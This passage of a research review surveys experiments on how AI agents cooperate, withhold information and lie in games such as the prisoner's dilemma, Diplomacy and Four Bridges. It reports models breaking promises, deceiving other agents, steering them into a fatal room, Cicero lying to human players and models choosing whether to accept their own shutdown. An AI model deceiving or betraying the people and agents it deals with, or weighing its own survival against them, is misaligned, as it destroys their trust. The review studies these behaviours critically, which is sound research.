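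A rough calculation shows how much unanswered requests and unsubmitted tasks could each matter. If every request has a 76.5% chance of an answer, the agent gets all four pieces for a task about 34% of the time. If it then submits 60.7% of the tasks it has all the pieces for, it completes about 21%, close to the 17.2% observed. The calculation probably overstates the harm from unanswered requests, because the system repeats them every round and several agents may hold the same piece.

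Overload seems a better explanation for o3-mini. The number of messages, estimated from the averages, rose from about 450 per game to about 800 when the system made the requests. An agent with that many messages to handle may forget to answer some and to submit its work. Only 0.1% of its private notes expressed an intention to withhold information or use it as leverage, which also fits this explanation. The games in that analysis had gone badly, with an average of 27 completed tasks, so success doesn't explain why such intentions were rare.

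GPT-5-mini is also a doubtful case. It answered 65.0% of requests when the system made them, compared with 45.4% otherwise, yet its score halved. The response rates are themselves uncertain, because a comparison of longer and shorter games in the same paper gives o3-mini's rate in the ordinary 20-round games as 70.5%, not 94.6%.

The case against o3 is much stronger. It answered only about 60% of requests in either condition, and many of its notes described information as something to trade, including one that called a piece "a great bargaining chip". A bonus of $1,000 for each piece shared, a tenth of the value of a task, almost tripled the number of tasks it completed. But o3 also improved by 83% when the prompt only told agents to request what they need, send what others ask for, and submit at once. It seems to have withheld information deliberately because it mistakenly thought the agents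 were supposed to trade rather than work together, which is closer to misplaced self-interest than to spite.

Agents in this design lose nothing by helping, so they can't be refusing to avoid a loss. Their high scores with automated sharing show that they are generally able to request and submit. But they may still fail to help because they can't cope with many requests. A cleaner version would also automate submission, and would send each agent no more requests than it receives in an ordinary game.

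### Partners who reason alike

Kundu and colleagues had models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. They asked the models to maximise their own points and told them how similar their partner was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. With no future rounds and no stated reason to help, the remaining reason to cooperate was the expectation that the partner would make the same move.

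Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether such information should matter, and a selfish player can take either side. On the causal view, the partner's move doesn't depend on the player's, so defecting still earns one more point whatever the partner does. On the evidential view, a player should treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar partner will choose.

Nearly all the models defected when the prompt didn't mention similarity, but six of the nine, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, cooperated more as similarity rose. All six defected at 0% and always cooperated once similarity reached somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, reasoning that two identical players would both see that defection was dominant. Claude Haiku 4.5, which cooperated most often at 80% similarity, didn't cooperate at all at 100%.

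The models often calculated payoffs explicitly in their reasoning, but they made different assumptions about what the partner would do if it didn't match their move. In one response at 80% similarity, Claude compared 1.6 points for cooperating with 1.4 for defecting. These are the values of 2*s* and 3 − 2*s*, so it assumed that the partner would otherwise make the opposite move, which gives a threshold of 3/4. More often, models assumed that the partner would otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2*s* and defecting is worth 1, which gives a threshold of 1/2.

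The two thresholds can describe the same partner. A partner that copies the player's decision half the time and otherwise tosses a coin will match the player's move three quarters of the time. A model told that its partner is "60% similar" could therefore reasonably cooperate or defect, depending on how it interprets the number.

The researchers also added 3 points to each player's payoff when its partner cooperated. Under their proposed theory, in which the partner copies the player's decision with the stated probability, this lowers the similarity threshold for cooperation from 50% to 20%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma did begin to cooperate at much lower similarity. The change would also make an altruist more cooperative, but an altruist with a fixed concern for others would have no reason to respond to the similarity score.

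This is fairly good evidence that several models cooperated to earn points for themselves. Retaliation was impossible because there was only one round, and the models defected when they had no similarity score, so they weren't cooperating out of general habit. In their written reasoning, they rarely mentioned the total for both players but increasingly mentioned that similar players would reach the same decision, in up to 96% of responses for some combinations of model and score. However, the prompt had asked them to play selfishly, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do without that instruction.

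Some of the cooperation was not based on sound calculation either. Gemini, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. When told that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini and Claude still cooperated more at higher scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored these meaningless scores, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Even a correct calculation of expected points is unsound if it relies on such a score.

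### Changing the partner, the audience and the reward

Similarity could also make a model care more about its partner, much as people favour their relatives. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, try to separate such concern from strategy without telling the model to be selfish. They cite a recent security incident in which OpenAI agents helped one another, apparently at the expense of their own tasks. The agents might have valued the group's success for its own sake, or helped only because the others shared their goals. An agent that cares about its copies should keep helping when their interests conflict with its own, while one that helps only because they share its goals should stop.

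Perrault and Wilder describe four kinds of experimental change and set out what each one assumes.

| Change | Assumption | Informative result |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model's choices public | Publicity changes only what it can gain by cooperating | More cooperation suggests a concern for reputation |
| Let it give up tasks it tends to choose, instead of credits | Such tasks are of little use for other goals | A sacrifice suggests concern for the partner |
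| Vary the partner in a way that has no strategic importance | The model has the same to gain from each partner | Different treatment suggests concern that depends on who the partner is |
| Vary the partner in a way that has strategic importance | Strategy and concern don't push in opposite directions and cancel out | Equal treatment suggests that cooperation is not strategic |

The opposite results are less informative. A model that treats two equally useful partners alike may care about both or neither.

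They tried these changes on GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 in an imaginary platform where model instances earn credits by completing tasks. Each instance pays 10 credits per round for computing, and shuts down permanently if its balance falls below zero. In one choice, the model has 9 credits and its partner has 20. The model can take 1 credit, which is just enough to survive, or earn nothing so that the partner receives 10,000.

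GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted its own shutdown when the prompt called the partner its "continuation", but almost never when the prompt called it a "fork". The descriptions were otherwise identical, and both gave the partner the same weights and the same conversation so far. Since the partners were equally useful to it, Perrault and Wilder infer that Sol places some value on partners it regards as close to itself.

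The inference has two weaknesses. First, one-word changes can also sway models in other games for no good reason. Second, a model that regards its continuation as itself would be acting out of self-interest in a broad sense, much as a person does when saving for old age. Sol also let its continuation shut down to gain 100 credits for itself, which is consistent with a player that adds up both balances regardless of which one survives.

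When only credits were at stake, Sol gave equal weight to its own credits and those of its continuation, its fork, or a model with similar goals, and less weight to other partners' credits. Equal weight corresponds to an *a* of 1, well above the 1/2 that would justify cooperating in a single prisoner's dilemma. In CoopEval, by contrast, recent models told to maximise their own points almost always defected in single games. When future partners could see its choices, Sol became more generous with credits and tasks, but no more willing to shut down or to keep its partner running. This suggests that reputation explains part of its generosity. However, Sol might also have taken the publicity as a hint about what the experimenters approved of, which would break the assumption behind the test.

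In the experiment with tasks, Sol and GLM would give up some credits to label data instead of tutoring, so the researchers offered them more tutoring in exchange for giving the partner more labelling. Sol accepted about half the time when the partner was its own continuation and less often for other partners. But the prompts didn't say which kind of task the partner would choose. A model could reasonably suppose that its continuation would also choose labelling and be less sure about a stranger, so its reluctance to make the trade for a stranger need not mean that it cared less about the stranger.

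GLM behaved much like Sol. It showed some willingness to keep every kind of partner running, at similar rates in public and in private. It was more generous with credits and tasks to less similar partners when its choices were public.

Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, valued nearly every partner's credits as highly as its own, accepted its own shutdown to help them, and refused to let them shut down for its benefit. Publicity generally made little difference. Perrault and Wilder conclude that most of its cooperation was not strategic. Of the results here, this comes closest to prosociality, because Fable gave something up for partners who could not repay it, without being instructed to.

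Even so, habit remains a possible explanation, since a rule of always favouring the other party would produce nearly the same choices. The main exception was that Fable was more willing to let a partner shut down if that partner had mostly spent its spare resources on video games, so it wasn't following a completely fixed rule. It may have cared less about the partner's survival than about whether somebody would put the credits to good use. That partner was also described as coming from an unknown family of models, which might have influenced the choice.

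A final condition added a few sentences saying that the choices were part of a simulated evaluation used in training, which rewarded each model for the average credits it accumulated over many runs. A selfish model could benefit from helping its copies if it expected them to do the same. Sol and GLM instead became less cooperative and mostly took the credits on offer. Fable began to value its copies' credits more than those of other partners, which fits a strategy of cooperating with the partners most likely to act as it does. It also became more willing to let copies shut down in exchange for credits.

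Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed all of this. Perrault and Wilder had another model check whether each response mentioned the motive that an experimental change was supposed to affect. For GLM, whose full reasoning was available, most of the change in behaviour occurred in responses that mentioned the motive. But when GLM shared out tasks, it treated the partner with the video games differently without clearly saying why. For Sol, only summaries of the reasoning were available, and in several conditions they hardly reflected the change in behaviour.

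Perrault and Wilder present the results as an illustration of their methods, and warn that current models can act very differently when the task or their suggested role changes. They expect later models to have more durable tendencies, because developers want agents that behave consistently over long periods of independent work. The experiments can identify likely reasons for a current model's choice on this platform, but the same model might have other reasons elsewhere.

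## Lying in Diplomacy and similar games

When players can talk before they move, an experimenter can compare an agent's words with its actions. Some games reward broken promises, and the people who play them lie too, so a broken promise may reveal less about an agent's dispositions than it seems to. It may seem more revealing than a low cooperation rate because people generally think worse of someone who offers help and then withholds it than of someone who never offered.

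### A betrayal in Diplomacy

Diplomacy's seven players command armies and fleets and compete for supply centres, the provinces that decide who wins. Before each turn, they can message one another privately about anything. They then write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. A unit can move, stay where it is, or support another unit, including another player's. Units of equal strength block each other, so a player who wants to take a defended province needs support and often has to ask another player for it.

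*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a lie in Diplomacy. England has a fleet in Norway, and Germany has one in the Skagerrak, the strait to the south. England offers to support the German fleet into Sweden, from which Germany could later take St Petersburg from Russia. Germany agrees, then orders its fleet to attack Norway instead. England has used its fleet's order to help Germany, and it will lose Norway if a second unit supports the attack. No rule makes Germany keep its word, though England can warn the other players.

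### Cicero and its critics

Meta's Cicero was the first AI agent to play the full game of Diplomacy, including the negotiation, at a human level. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes its two main parts. A planner infers what the other players believe and intend, partly from their messages, and chooses moves. A language model then writes messages to advance the plan. For example, if Cicero is playing France and plans to send a fleet to Portugal, the language model receives that move and writes messages to fit it. In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average.

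The researchers also tried to make Cicero honest. They trained the language model on messages they had classed as truthful, and trained it to describe the moves Cicero actually expected to make. They called Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and one of them said it would "never intentionally backstab" an ally.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined the game records in *AI Deception* and disagreed. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. It also agreed with England on a demilitarised zone, then quickly proposed to Germany that they attack England. In a different game, after a technical fault took it offline for ten minutes, it told a player it had been on the phone with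 its girlfriend.

Cicero's design may explain the last of these. A message about a phone call describes no move, so matching messages to planned moves would not have prevented it. The language model was trained on people's messages and may simply have produced the sort of excuse a person would give. Park and colleagues point out that the excuse could still have helped Cicero by making it seem human.

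### How a sincere promise can break

A planner can also break a promise that was true when the agent made it. Suppose Germany's planner estimates a 30% chance of winning if its fleet goes to Sweden and 25% if it goes to Denmark. The language model tells England that the fleet will go to Sweden. France then sends a threatening message, and the planner revises its estimates to 28% for Sweden and 35% for Denmark. The agent sends the fleet to Denmark without telling England.

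The planner in this example gives no weight to what Germany has said. One could add a cost *k* for breaking a promise, so that the agent breaks its word only if

*V*(new move) − *V*(promised move) > *k*

where *V* is the estimated chance of winning. Here the difference is 7 percentage points, so an agent with a *k* of 10 points would still go to Sweden. One with a *k* of zero would abandon any promise as soon as something better came up, even if it never said anything it believed to be false. Speaking sincerely and keeping one's word are therefore separate dispositions, and training a model to describe its current plan accurately encourages only sincerity.

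In the North Sea case, Park and colleagues note that Cicero offered England protection only after it had arranged the attack with Germany, so a change of plan doesn't explain the offer. This is strong evidence against the claim that Cicero would never intentionally backstab. The exchanges don't show how often it did so, because Park and colleagues selected them as examples.

Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure how often Cicero and human players broke their promises. They ran 24 games of Diplomacy in which two to four people played alongside several copies of Cicero, and used software to compare the moves that players promised with the orders they gave. The software flagged a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5% of their messages to one another. The rates are low partly because most messages contain no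 promise. They are also imprecise, because only about half of the flagged cases were real and the software missed more than a quarter of the broken commitments. Still, they provide no evidence that Cicero broke its word more often than people did.

The players, however, thought that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They were poor judges, correctly identifying only five lies in 2,276 messages from other people. They also knew that they were playing with a bot, which may have made them suspicious. They labelled 273 of their own messages to Cicero (roughly 5%) as lies, and 45 of their messages to one another (roughly 2%).

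Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, apparently without being especially persuasive. When it suggested a move that a person hadn't planned, the person adopted it 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from other people. In games among copies of Cicero, the most helpful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Park and colleagues say that repeated deception helped Cicero win the North Sea game by a wide margin. Deception may have helped in that game, but the other results suggest that Cicero owed its general success mostly to tactics.

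### General language models at the same board

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had language models play from a written description of the board, with no special training. They tracked the promises of four models, each playing France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises, and another judged whether the next set of orders kept them. The table shows the percentage of each type of promise that the models broke.

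| Model | Not to attack | Not to interfere | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models broke the promises that would have limited their freedom most. Incompetence explains the last two columns at least as well. A player can keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing, but has to write a valid order to keep a promise of support. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders, and support orders were often among the invalid ones. When a model failed to give a valid order, the software made the unit hold its position, and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise.

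Such errors can't easily explain the difference between Kimi and Gemini in the first two columns, because a unit that holds its position attacks nobody. Kimi broke 51.2% of its promises overall and Gemini 35.2%. Kimi made more promises to join attacks, which all the models often broke, but Kimi's overall rate would still have been about 48% with Gemini's mix of promises. The two models scored similarly, so Kimi doesn't seem to have gained much from its extra betrayals. These results are fair evidence that the models play differently, though they rest on eight games each and on a judge that couldn't distinguish a lie from a change of plan.

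There is also weak evidence that agreements can restrain a model. In games without messages, OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi by 3.1 points. With messages, it led by only 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that o3, which stayed on good terms with other players even as its forces grew, may have been reluctant to take territory from allies. If so, its *k* was above zero. Or Kimi may simply have gained more than o3 from being able to negotiate.

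The prompt strongly affected how aggressively the models played. With the original prompt, Mistral Small ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time, which wastes most turns. Three increasingly aggressive prompts lowered its hold rate to 45.8%, then 40.8%, then 24.1%. The last of these told the model that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". With that prompt, another small model, Devstral Small, won nine games out of ten instead of three. Only the prompt changed, so the models' aggression under it is poor evidence of an aggressive disposition. The comparison tracked orders and not promises, so it does not show whether the prompts also led to more betrayals.

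### Permission to lie

Diplomacy players know that deceit is part of the game. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) told agents in only some games that they were allowed to lie. Twenty copies of GPT-5 mini ran rival economies that depended on a shared natural resource. Each could attack one neighbour per turn and declared whom, if anyone, it would attack on the next turn.

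Without permission, 44% of the declarations didn't match what the agent did next, compared with 65% when it had permission. These mismatches included bluffs, in which an agent threatened an attack and didn't carry it out; diversions, in which it attacked someone other than the neighbour it had named; and backstabs, in which it promised peace and then attacked. Permission raised the share of diversions from 17% to 34%, which accounts for most of the overall increase. Backstabs made up only about 0.4% to 2% of declarations.

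The 44% figure probably overstates lying. The agents declared their attacks a turn ahead, and before they acted, a target might have armed itself or another neighbour might have become weaker. The researchers counted every mismatch between declaration and action as a lie, without checking what the agent had intended. The increase when the prompt permitted lying is more informative, because changing circumstances alone should produce mismatches with or without permission. Permission seems to have made the agents either say more things they didn't mean or become more willing to go back on what they had said.

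The low backstabbing rate is hard to interpret because it is a share of all declarations, not of promises of peace. If agents seldom promised peace, they could have broken a large proportion of those promises and the rate would still be 2%. The other version of the prompt also did not forbid lying, so an agent that lied under it may have assumed that bluffing was allowed in a game about conquest.

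### The same model in different games

Even with the same instructions, a model's honesty varies greatly between games. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on six one-round games and found that the models departed from a public announcement in 56.6% of cases. The researchers wrote the announcements, so the models had not chosen to make the promises they broke.

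The study also sorted these departures by who gains, a distinction that a simple count of broken promises would miss. Suppose three people each say they will do an unpleasant job that needs only one person. If one of them quietly backs out and the other two don't, that person saves the effort and nobody is worse off. But if a fisher who promised to limit their catch takes more and the lake's fish stock collapses, everyone suffers.

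In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues had groups of five agents play ten rounds of each game. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, wrote its own announcement telling the others what it would do, and then chose an action. When grouped only with copies of itself, Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in one game and broke 61.9% of them in another. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6% across games.

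Claude's perfect record came from the weakest-link game, in which players choose how much effort to make and everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. If the others announce an effort of 3 and mean it, a player who gives 2 lowers everyone's reward, including its own, and one who gives 4 wastes effort. The best reply is also 3, so an agent that attached no importance to promises could still keep all of them. The 61.9% came from the volunteer's dilemma, in which one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses. A player who expects someone else to volunteer can gain by backing out. A *k* of zero could explain both figures, so Claude's record in the weakest-link game isn't strong evidence of honesty.

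The private plans help separate lies from changes of mind. In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaks were already in the agent's plan. An agent might write, for example, that it would announce a cheap meal and order an expensive one. However, the prompt included an instruction to maximise the agent's own outcome and separate questions about what it would do and what it would say. This may have suggested that the two answers should differ.

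The restaurant game also shows that a false announcement need not be selfish. Five diners split the bill equally. Each gets 3 points if all order cheap meals and 2 if all order expensive ones. A diner gains 3.8 points by ordering the expensive meal, whatever the others do. Groups of GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of their announcements, ordered expensive meals, and earned 2 points each. Groups of Llama broke 98.4%, but by announcing expensive meals and ordering cheap ones, and they earned 2.99 points each.

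GPT-5.2's announcements remained false for all ten rounds, although the agents rated their trust in one another at only about 1 out of 5. With trust that low, the lies can hardly have gained them anything. An agent with even a slight preference for honesty would have admitted that it was going to order the expensive meal, since it had nothing to lose by doing so. When GPT-5.2 played in groups with Claude, both models were admitting this by the fourth round, but they had not become any more cooperative. They still ordered expensive meals and still earned 2 points each.

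### A secret that could save the others

Agents can also deceive without making a promise. In *Four Bridges* (2026), Casey, Simeone and colleagues placed four agents in front of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, and the fourth is a "death room". An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points, two agents in the same food room score 1 point each, and three or more score nothing. An agent that enters the death room loses a point. One agent learns from a private message which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anyone has this information.

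If the informed agent keeps quiet and each agent takes a different room, it scores 2 and the group scores 2 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 5. If it warns the others and they spread out over the three food rooms, two of the four agents have to share, and the group scores 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6. The informed agent has an even chance of being one of those two, so its expected score is 1.5. On these assumptions, keeping quiet raises its expected score by half a point and lowers the other three agents' combined expected score by 1.5 points.

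Each of eight models played the informed agent in 49 games. They deceived the others in 73% of games, but the rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Casey and colleagues define deception broadly enough to include staying silent, which is mostly what Grok did. The two Claude models usually went further and proposed that another agent take the deadly room. In one game, Opus 5 wrote privately that whoever went there would die, "but that's not my problem".

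The prompt told every agent to maximise its score, and the researchers accept that withholding the information is a rational strategy, but they say it is still deceptive. Some agents may also have thought they were supposed to keep the secret. Claude Sonnet 5 once noted that revealing what it knew could be "against rules", although no rule prohibited it. Such a belief might excuse an agent's silence, but it doesn't explain why an agent would send somebody else into the room.

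Deception was also less useful than the calculation suggests. The informed agent ended up alone in a food room in 91% of games, and its honesty made little difference to this, mainly because the others often ignored warnings. Honesty was a disadvantage, however, in another set of games, where Qwen3.6-27B played with three copies of Gemma 4 31B, which were more willing to believe it. When the researchers altered Qwen's internal activity to make it honest, its deception rate fell from 86% to zero, but the share of games in which it got a food room to itself fell from 80% to 27%.

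When the informed agent was told in the prompt that the death room was permanently fatal, only Opus 5 behaved much differently, and it still deceived the others in 76% of games. The models may have been indifferent to the other agents or may have regarded a death in a game as fictional.

In the other, all the agents learned that one of them knew which room was deadly. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, from 90% to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Opus 5. Casey and colleagues think that the others' questions were a major reason. Many models seem to have been willing to stay silent or mislead unsuspecting agents, but not to lie when asked directly. Fable 5 and Grok still deceived the others in most games. The number of games with outright false statements rose from one to 42, and in 39 of those the informed agent denied knowing anything when asked.

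### When a bluff counts against an agent

The usual defence of agents that deceive in these games is that bluffing is a legitimate move. Players accept the possibility of deceit when they join the game, as poker players do. Park and colleagues include a poker program's bluffs in their survey of AI deception, but few people would conclude from those bluffs that the program would lie about anything else. An agent told to win that refuses to bluff may be playing badly.

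This is a good defence of Cicero's North Sea trick as a move in Diplomacy, but it doesn't support the claim that Cicero would never do such a thing on purpose. The defence also gets weaker the less a game's players expect lies. The agents in *Four Bridges* weren't told to deceive and had no reason to think the others had agreed to deception.

Critics can argue further that some agents deceive when lying is neither permitted nor useful. GPT-5.2's announcements in the restaurant are the closest example here, since nobody believed them. But the instruction to maximise its outcome could have implied permission to lie, and the model could have kept lying out of habit because it had no incentive to stop. An experimenter would have to change one thing at a time to decide between these explanations.

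| Change | Innocent explanation it tests | Result that would count against the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permit lying, forbid it, or don't mention it | Lying is part of the game | It lies when the rules forbid it |
| Remove any benefit from being believed | It lies only to score points | It goes on lying |
| Let it correct its statement before moving | Its plans changed | It leaves the statement uncorrected |
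| Give it the same task when keeping its word also pays best | It can't do what it promised | It succeeds here but not when breaking its word pays |
| Have another player ask it directly | It considers silence acceptable | It gives a false answer |

The most important gap is that none of these experiments included a version that forbade lying. If GPT-5 mini's false declarations disappeared under a prohibition, the 65% rate would mostly show that it makes them when its instructions allow it. If they continued even when it could correct them without penalty, they could no longer be explained as playing by the rules. The prompt would need to say that honesty takes priority over the score, so that the agent would not have to guess which instruction mattered more.

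The experimenter could then measure how much an agent values keeping its word. In the restaurant, an agent could first promise to order the cheap meal, and the experimenter could raise the gain from ordering the expensive one in steps from zero to 3.8 points. An agent might order the cheap meal out of concern for the other diners, so a second group should face the same choices without having promised anything. If agents in the first group keep ordering the cheap meal until the gain reaches 2 points, and those in the second only until it reaches 0.5, keeping the promise is worth about 1.5 points to them.

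## Whether conduct in games predicts conduct elsewhere

The restaurant experiment could show that keeping its word is worth 1.5 points to an agent when it orders dinner. A company that wants the agent to deal with suppliers still needs to know, for example, whether it will honour an agreed price when a better offer arrives. Research on whether conduct in games predicts conduct elsewhere goes back much further for people than for AI agents.

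### Consistent play among people

In 2014, Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand found that Americans who cooperated in one economic game tended to cooperate in others, a pattern they called the "cooperative phenotype". Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, looked for the same pattern in more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. The table shows how strongly people's choices in one game correlated with their choices in another.

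| Games compared | Country | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game and public goods game | Norway | 605 | 0.22 |
| Dictator game and public goods game | United States | 582 | 0.31 |
| Dictator game and public goods game | Austria | 320 | 0.13 |
| Dictator game and public goods game | Sweden | 199 | 0.12 |
| Public goods game and prisoner's dilemma | Norway | 456 | 0.13 |
| Dictator game and prisoner's dilemma | Norway | 915 | 0.05 |

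A correlation of 0.22 means that two choices share about 5% of their variation (0.22 squared), while a correlation of 1 would mean that one choice perfectly predicted the other. Choices in the prisoner's dilemma, the game that AI researchers use most, had almost no connection with giving in the dictator game. This may be partly because the prisoner's dilemma offers only two moves, and a player's choice also depends on what they expect their partner to do.

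The tendency lasted for at least four months. Norwegians who had given nothing in the first round of games cooperated about 30% of the time in the second, compared with about 50% for those who had given part of their money and 60% for those who had given all of it. Reigstad and colleagues calculated a stability score for each person, which was 1 minus the change in their average cooperation, and 70.8% of people scored above 0.67. That score may make people look steadier than they are, because someone who gave half their money in the first round cannot score below 0.5, whatever they do in the second.

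*Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* covers a wider range of behaviour. The same people faced ten situations testing generosity, trust, fairness and free-riding, among other things, and tended to behave consistently across them.

### Generosity under observation

All these choices took place in experiments, and people may be more generous there than elsewhere. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, list five influences on behaviour besides money: moral concerns, scrutiny by others, the context of the decision, who chooses to take part, and the size of the stakes. They write the value of an action *a* to a person as

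*U* = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*)

where *W* is the effect on the person's wealth and *M* is the moral cost or benefit. The stakes *v* affect both. The moral part also depends on the strength of the social norm *n* and the degree of scrutiny *s*. A traveller who tips in a restaurant they will never visit again loses money but avoids feeling mean, and the feeling is probably stronger with a client at the table.

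Suppose Ann and Ben can each keep £3 or give it away. Keeping it would bother Ann as much as losing £4, and Ben as much as losing £1. In private, Ann gives the money away and Ben keeps it. If an experimenter's presence adds £2.50 to each person's discomfort, both give the money away. The experiment then overstates Ben's generosity and hides the difference between them.

If Ann and Ben could choose any amount, Ann might still give more. The experiment would then rank them correctly but overstate how much each gives in private. A test can therefore predict who is more generous without accurately predicting how generous anyone will be.

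### From the laboratory to the street

*On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) compared how the same 363 people in London behaved in games and in everyday situations. Participants came to a laboratory on three days of one week. On the second day they played seven one-off games for money, including dictator, trust and public goods games, and the ultimatum game, in which the second player can reject a proposed split and leave both with nothing. On the third day they did an unrelated task, collected £30 in notes and small coins, and met a research assistant on the way out.

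The assistant made one of five requests. Of the people asked, 88% helped carry two boxes to the basement and 70% lent their phone for a quick call. The other three requests were for donations, and 58% gave to a children's charity, 50% to the laboratory's own research and 33% to an environmental charity.

Two thirds of the correlations between people's decisions in the games were statistically significant. Only one of the 48 correlations between decisions in the games and behaviour outside them was significant, and chance alone would produce about two. Decisions in the games were also only weakly correlated with how often participants reported having done things like giving to charity or carrying a stranger's bags, with no correlation above 0.2.

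The study could easily have missed a weak connection, because each request went to 44 to 73 people. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant. Almost everyone carried the boxes, which left little variation to predict. However, the three requests for money went to 180 people in total, enough for a correlation of about 0.15 to be significant for the games that everyone played. None of the games predicted these donations either.

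The journal version, *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (2019), added an analysis of earlier research. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) report in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* that 39.7% of the correlations in that research were significant and that the average correlation was 0.14. Even this average may be too high if researchers were less likely to publish studies that found no connection.

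### How play can be consistent and still predict little

Games resemble one another in ways that everyday situations don't. They state the payoffs exactly, the money comes from the experimenter, and the players know that someone is studying them. Suppose that a general concern for others accounts for 15% of the differences between people in any game. Their attitude to experiments, such as a belief that the researcher hopes to see them share, accounts for another 25%. The rest comes from chance and from details of the particular game, and the three influences are unrelated. Choices in two games then have a correlation of

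0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40

If concern for others also accounts for 15% of the differences in behavior outside the laboratory, and is all that a game and an everyday act have in common, the correlation between the two is 0.15. Adding more games would confirm that people play consistently but would not much improve predictions of what they do elsewhere.

Alternatively, the everyday acts may be the unreliable measure. Someone may refuse to carry a box because they are late for a train. *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports a study in which people recorded their helpful acts for 14 days and played three games on seven occasions. The games predicted single acts poorly, but the predictions were much better when the researchers combined many acts and many rounds of play.

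Combining acts helps because accidents such as a late train partly cancel out. If a game has a correlation *r* with one act, and any two acts by the same person have a correlation *ρ*, the game's correlation with the average of *k* acts is

*r* · √*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1) · *ρ*)

With *r* at 0.14, *ρ* at 0.10 and 14 acts, this comes to about 0.35. A game that barely predicts whether somebody will help on a particular afternoon can therefore help predict how helpful they are over a fortnight.

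Researchers can also make the game more like the behaviour it is meant to predict. In their study of donations, Wang and Navarro-Martinez started with an ordinary €5 dictator game and added features of a street collection one at a time. Some days later, the participants walked past a woman collecting for a different charity in a university square.

| Version of the game | People | Correlation with the later donation |
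|---|---|---|
| Share €5 with another participant | 102 | 0.21 |
| Share €5 with a charity | 102 | about 0.18 |
| Earn the €5 first, then share it with a charity | 101 | about 0.58 |
| Earn about €5, then meet a collector with a bucket | 98 | 0.65 |

A correlation of 0.65 between two separate acts is very high. Most of the increase came when participants had to earn the money. When the experimenter handed them the money, people gave generously to charity, including many who later gave nothing in the square.

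The added features did not help predict who would look up volunteering opportunities a few weeks later. The last version may also have succeeded partly because people want to be consistent, so someone who has just refused one collector may refuse the next. Control groups who skipped the first version or the last gave similar amounts in the square, so playing didn't change average donations, but it could still have made individuals more likely to repeat their earlier choices.

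It is often unclear which everyday behaviour a game should predict. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals that used such games. Thirty-four of them linked the games to settings outside the laboratory, including charity, taxation, sibling rivalry and the choice of tattoos. With so many possible links, a researcher can explain away a failed prediction by saying the game was never meant to predict that behaviour, or find an analogy to explain any correlation that turns up.

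### Agents that run a business

No study seems to have tested whether the way a set of AI models play abstract games predicts their conduct in less game-like work. Perrault and Wilder say a necessary next step is to gather evidence on when findings from simplified tests predict behaviour in realistic settings. Most of the evidence so far compares one artificial task with another, and even those results are mixed. In Abels and colleagues' study, models shared tokens generously but acted in their own interest in social dilemmas.

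Simulated businesses come closest to a test that is less like a game. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language model runs a vending machine business over a long simulated period. It orders stock, sends emails, and instructs an assistant that fills the machine. The shortest run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet lasted about 18 simulated days. The model acted as if its orders had arrived before they had, so the assistant had nothing to put in the machine. The model searched for a support team that did not exist, announced that the business had closed, and then complained about "unauthorized fees" when the daily charges continued.

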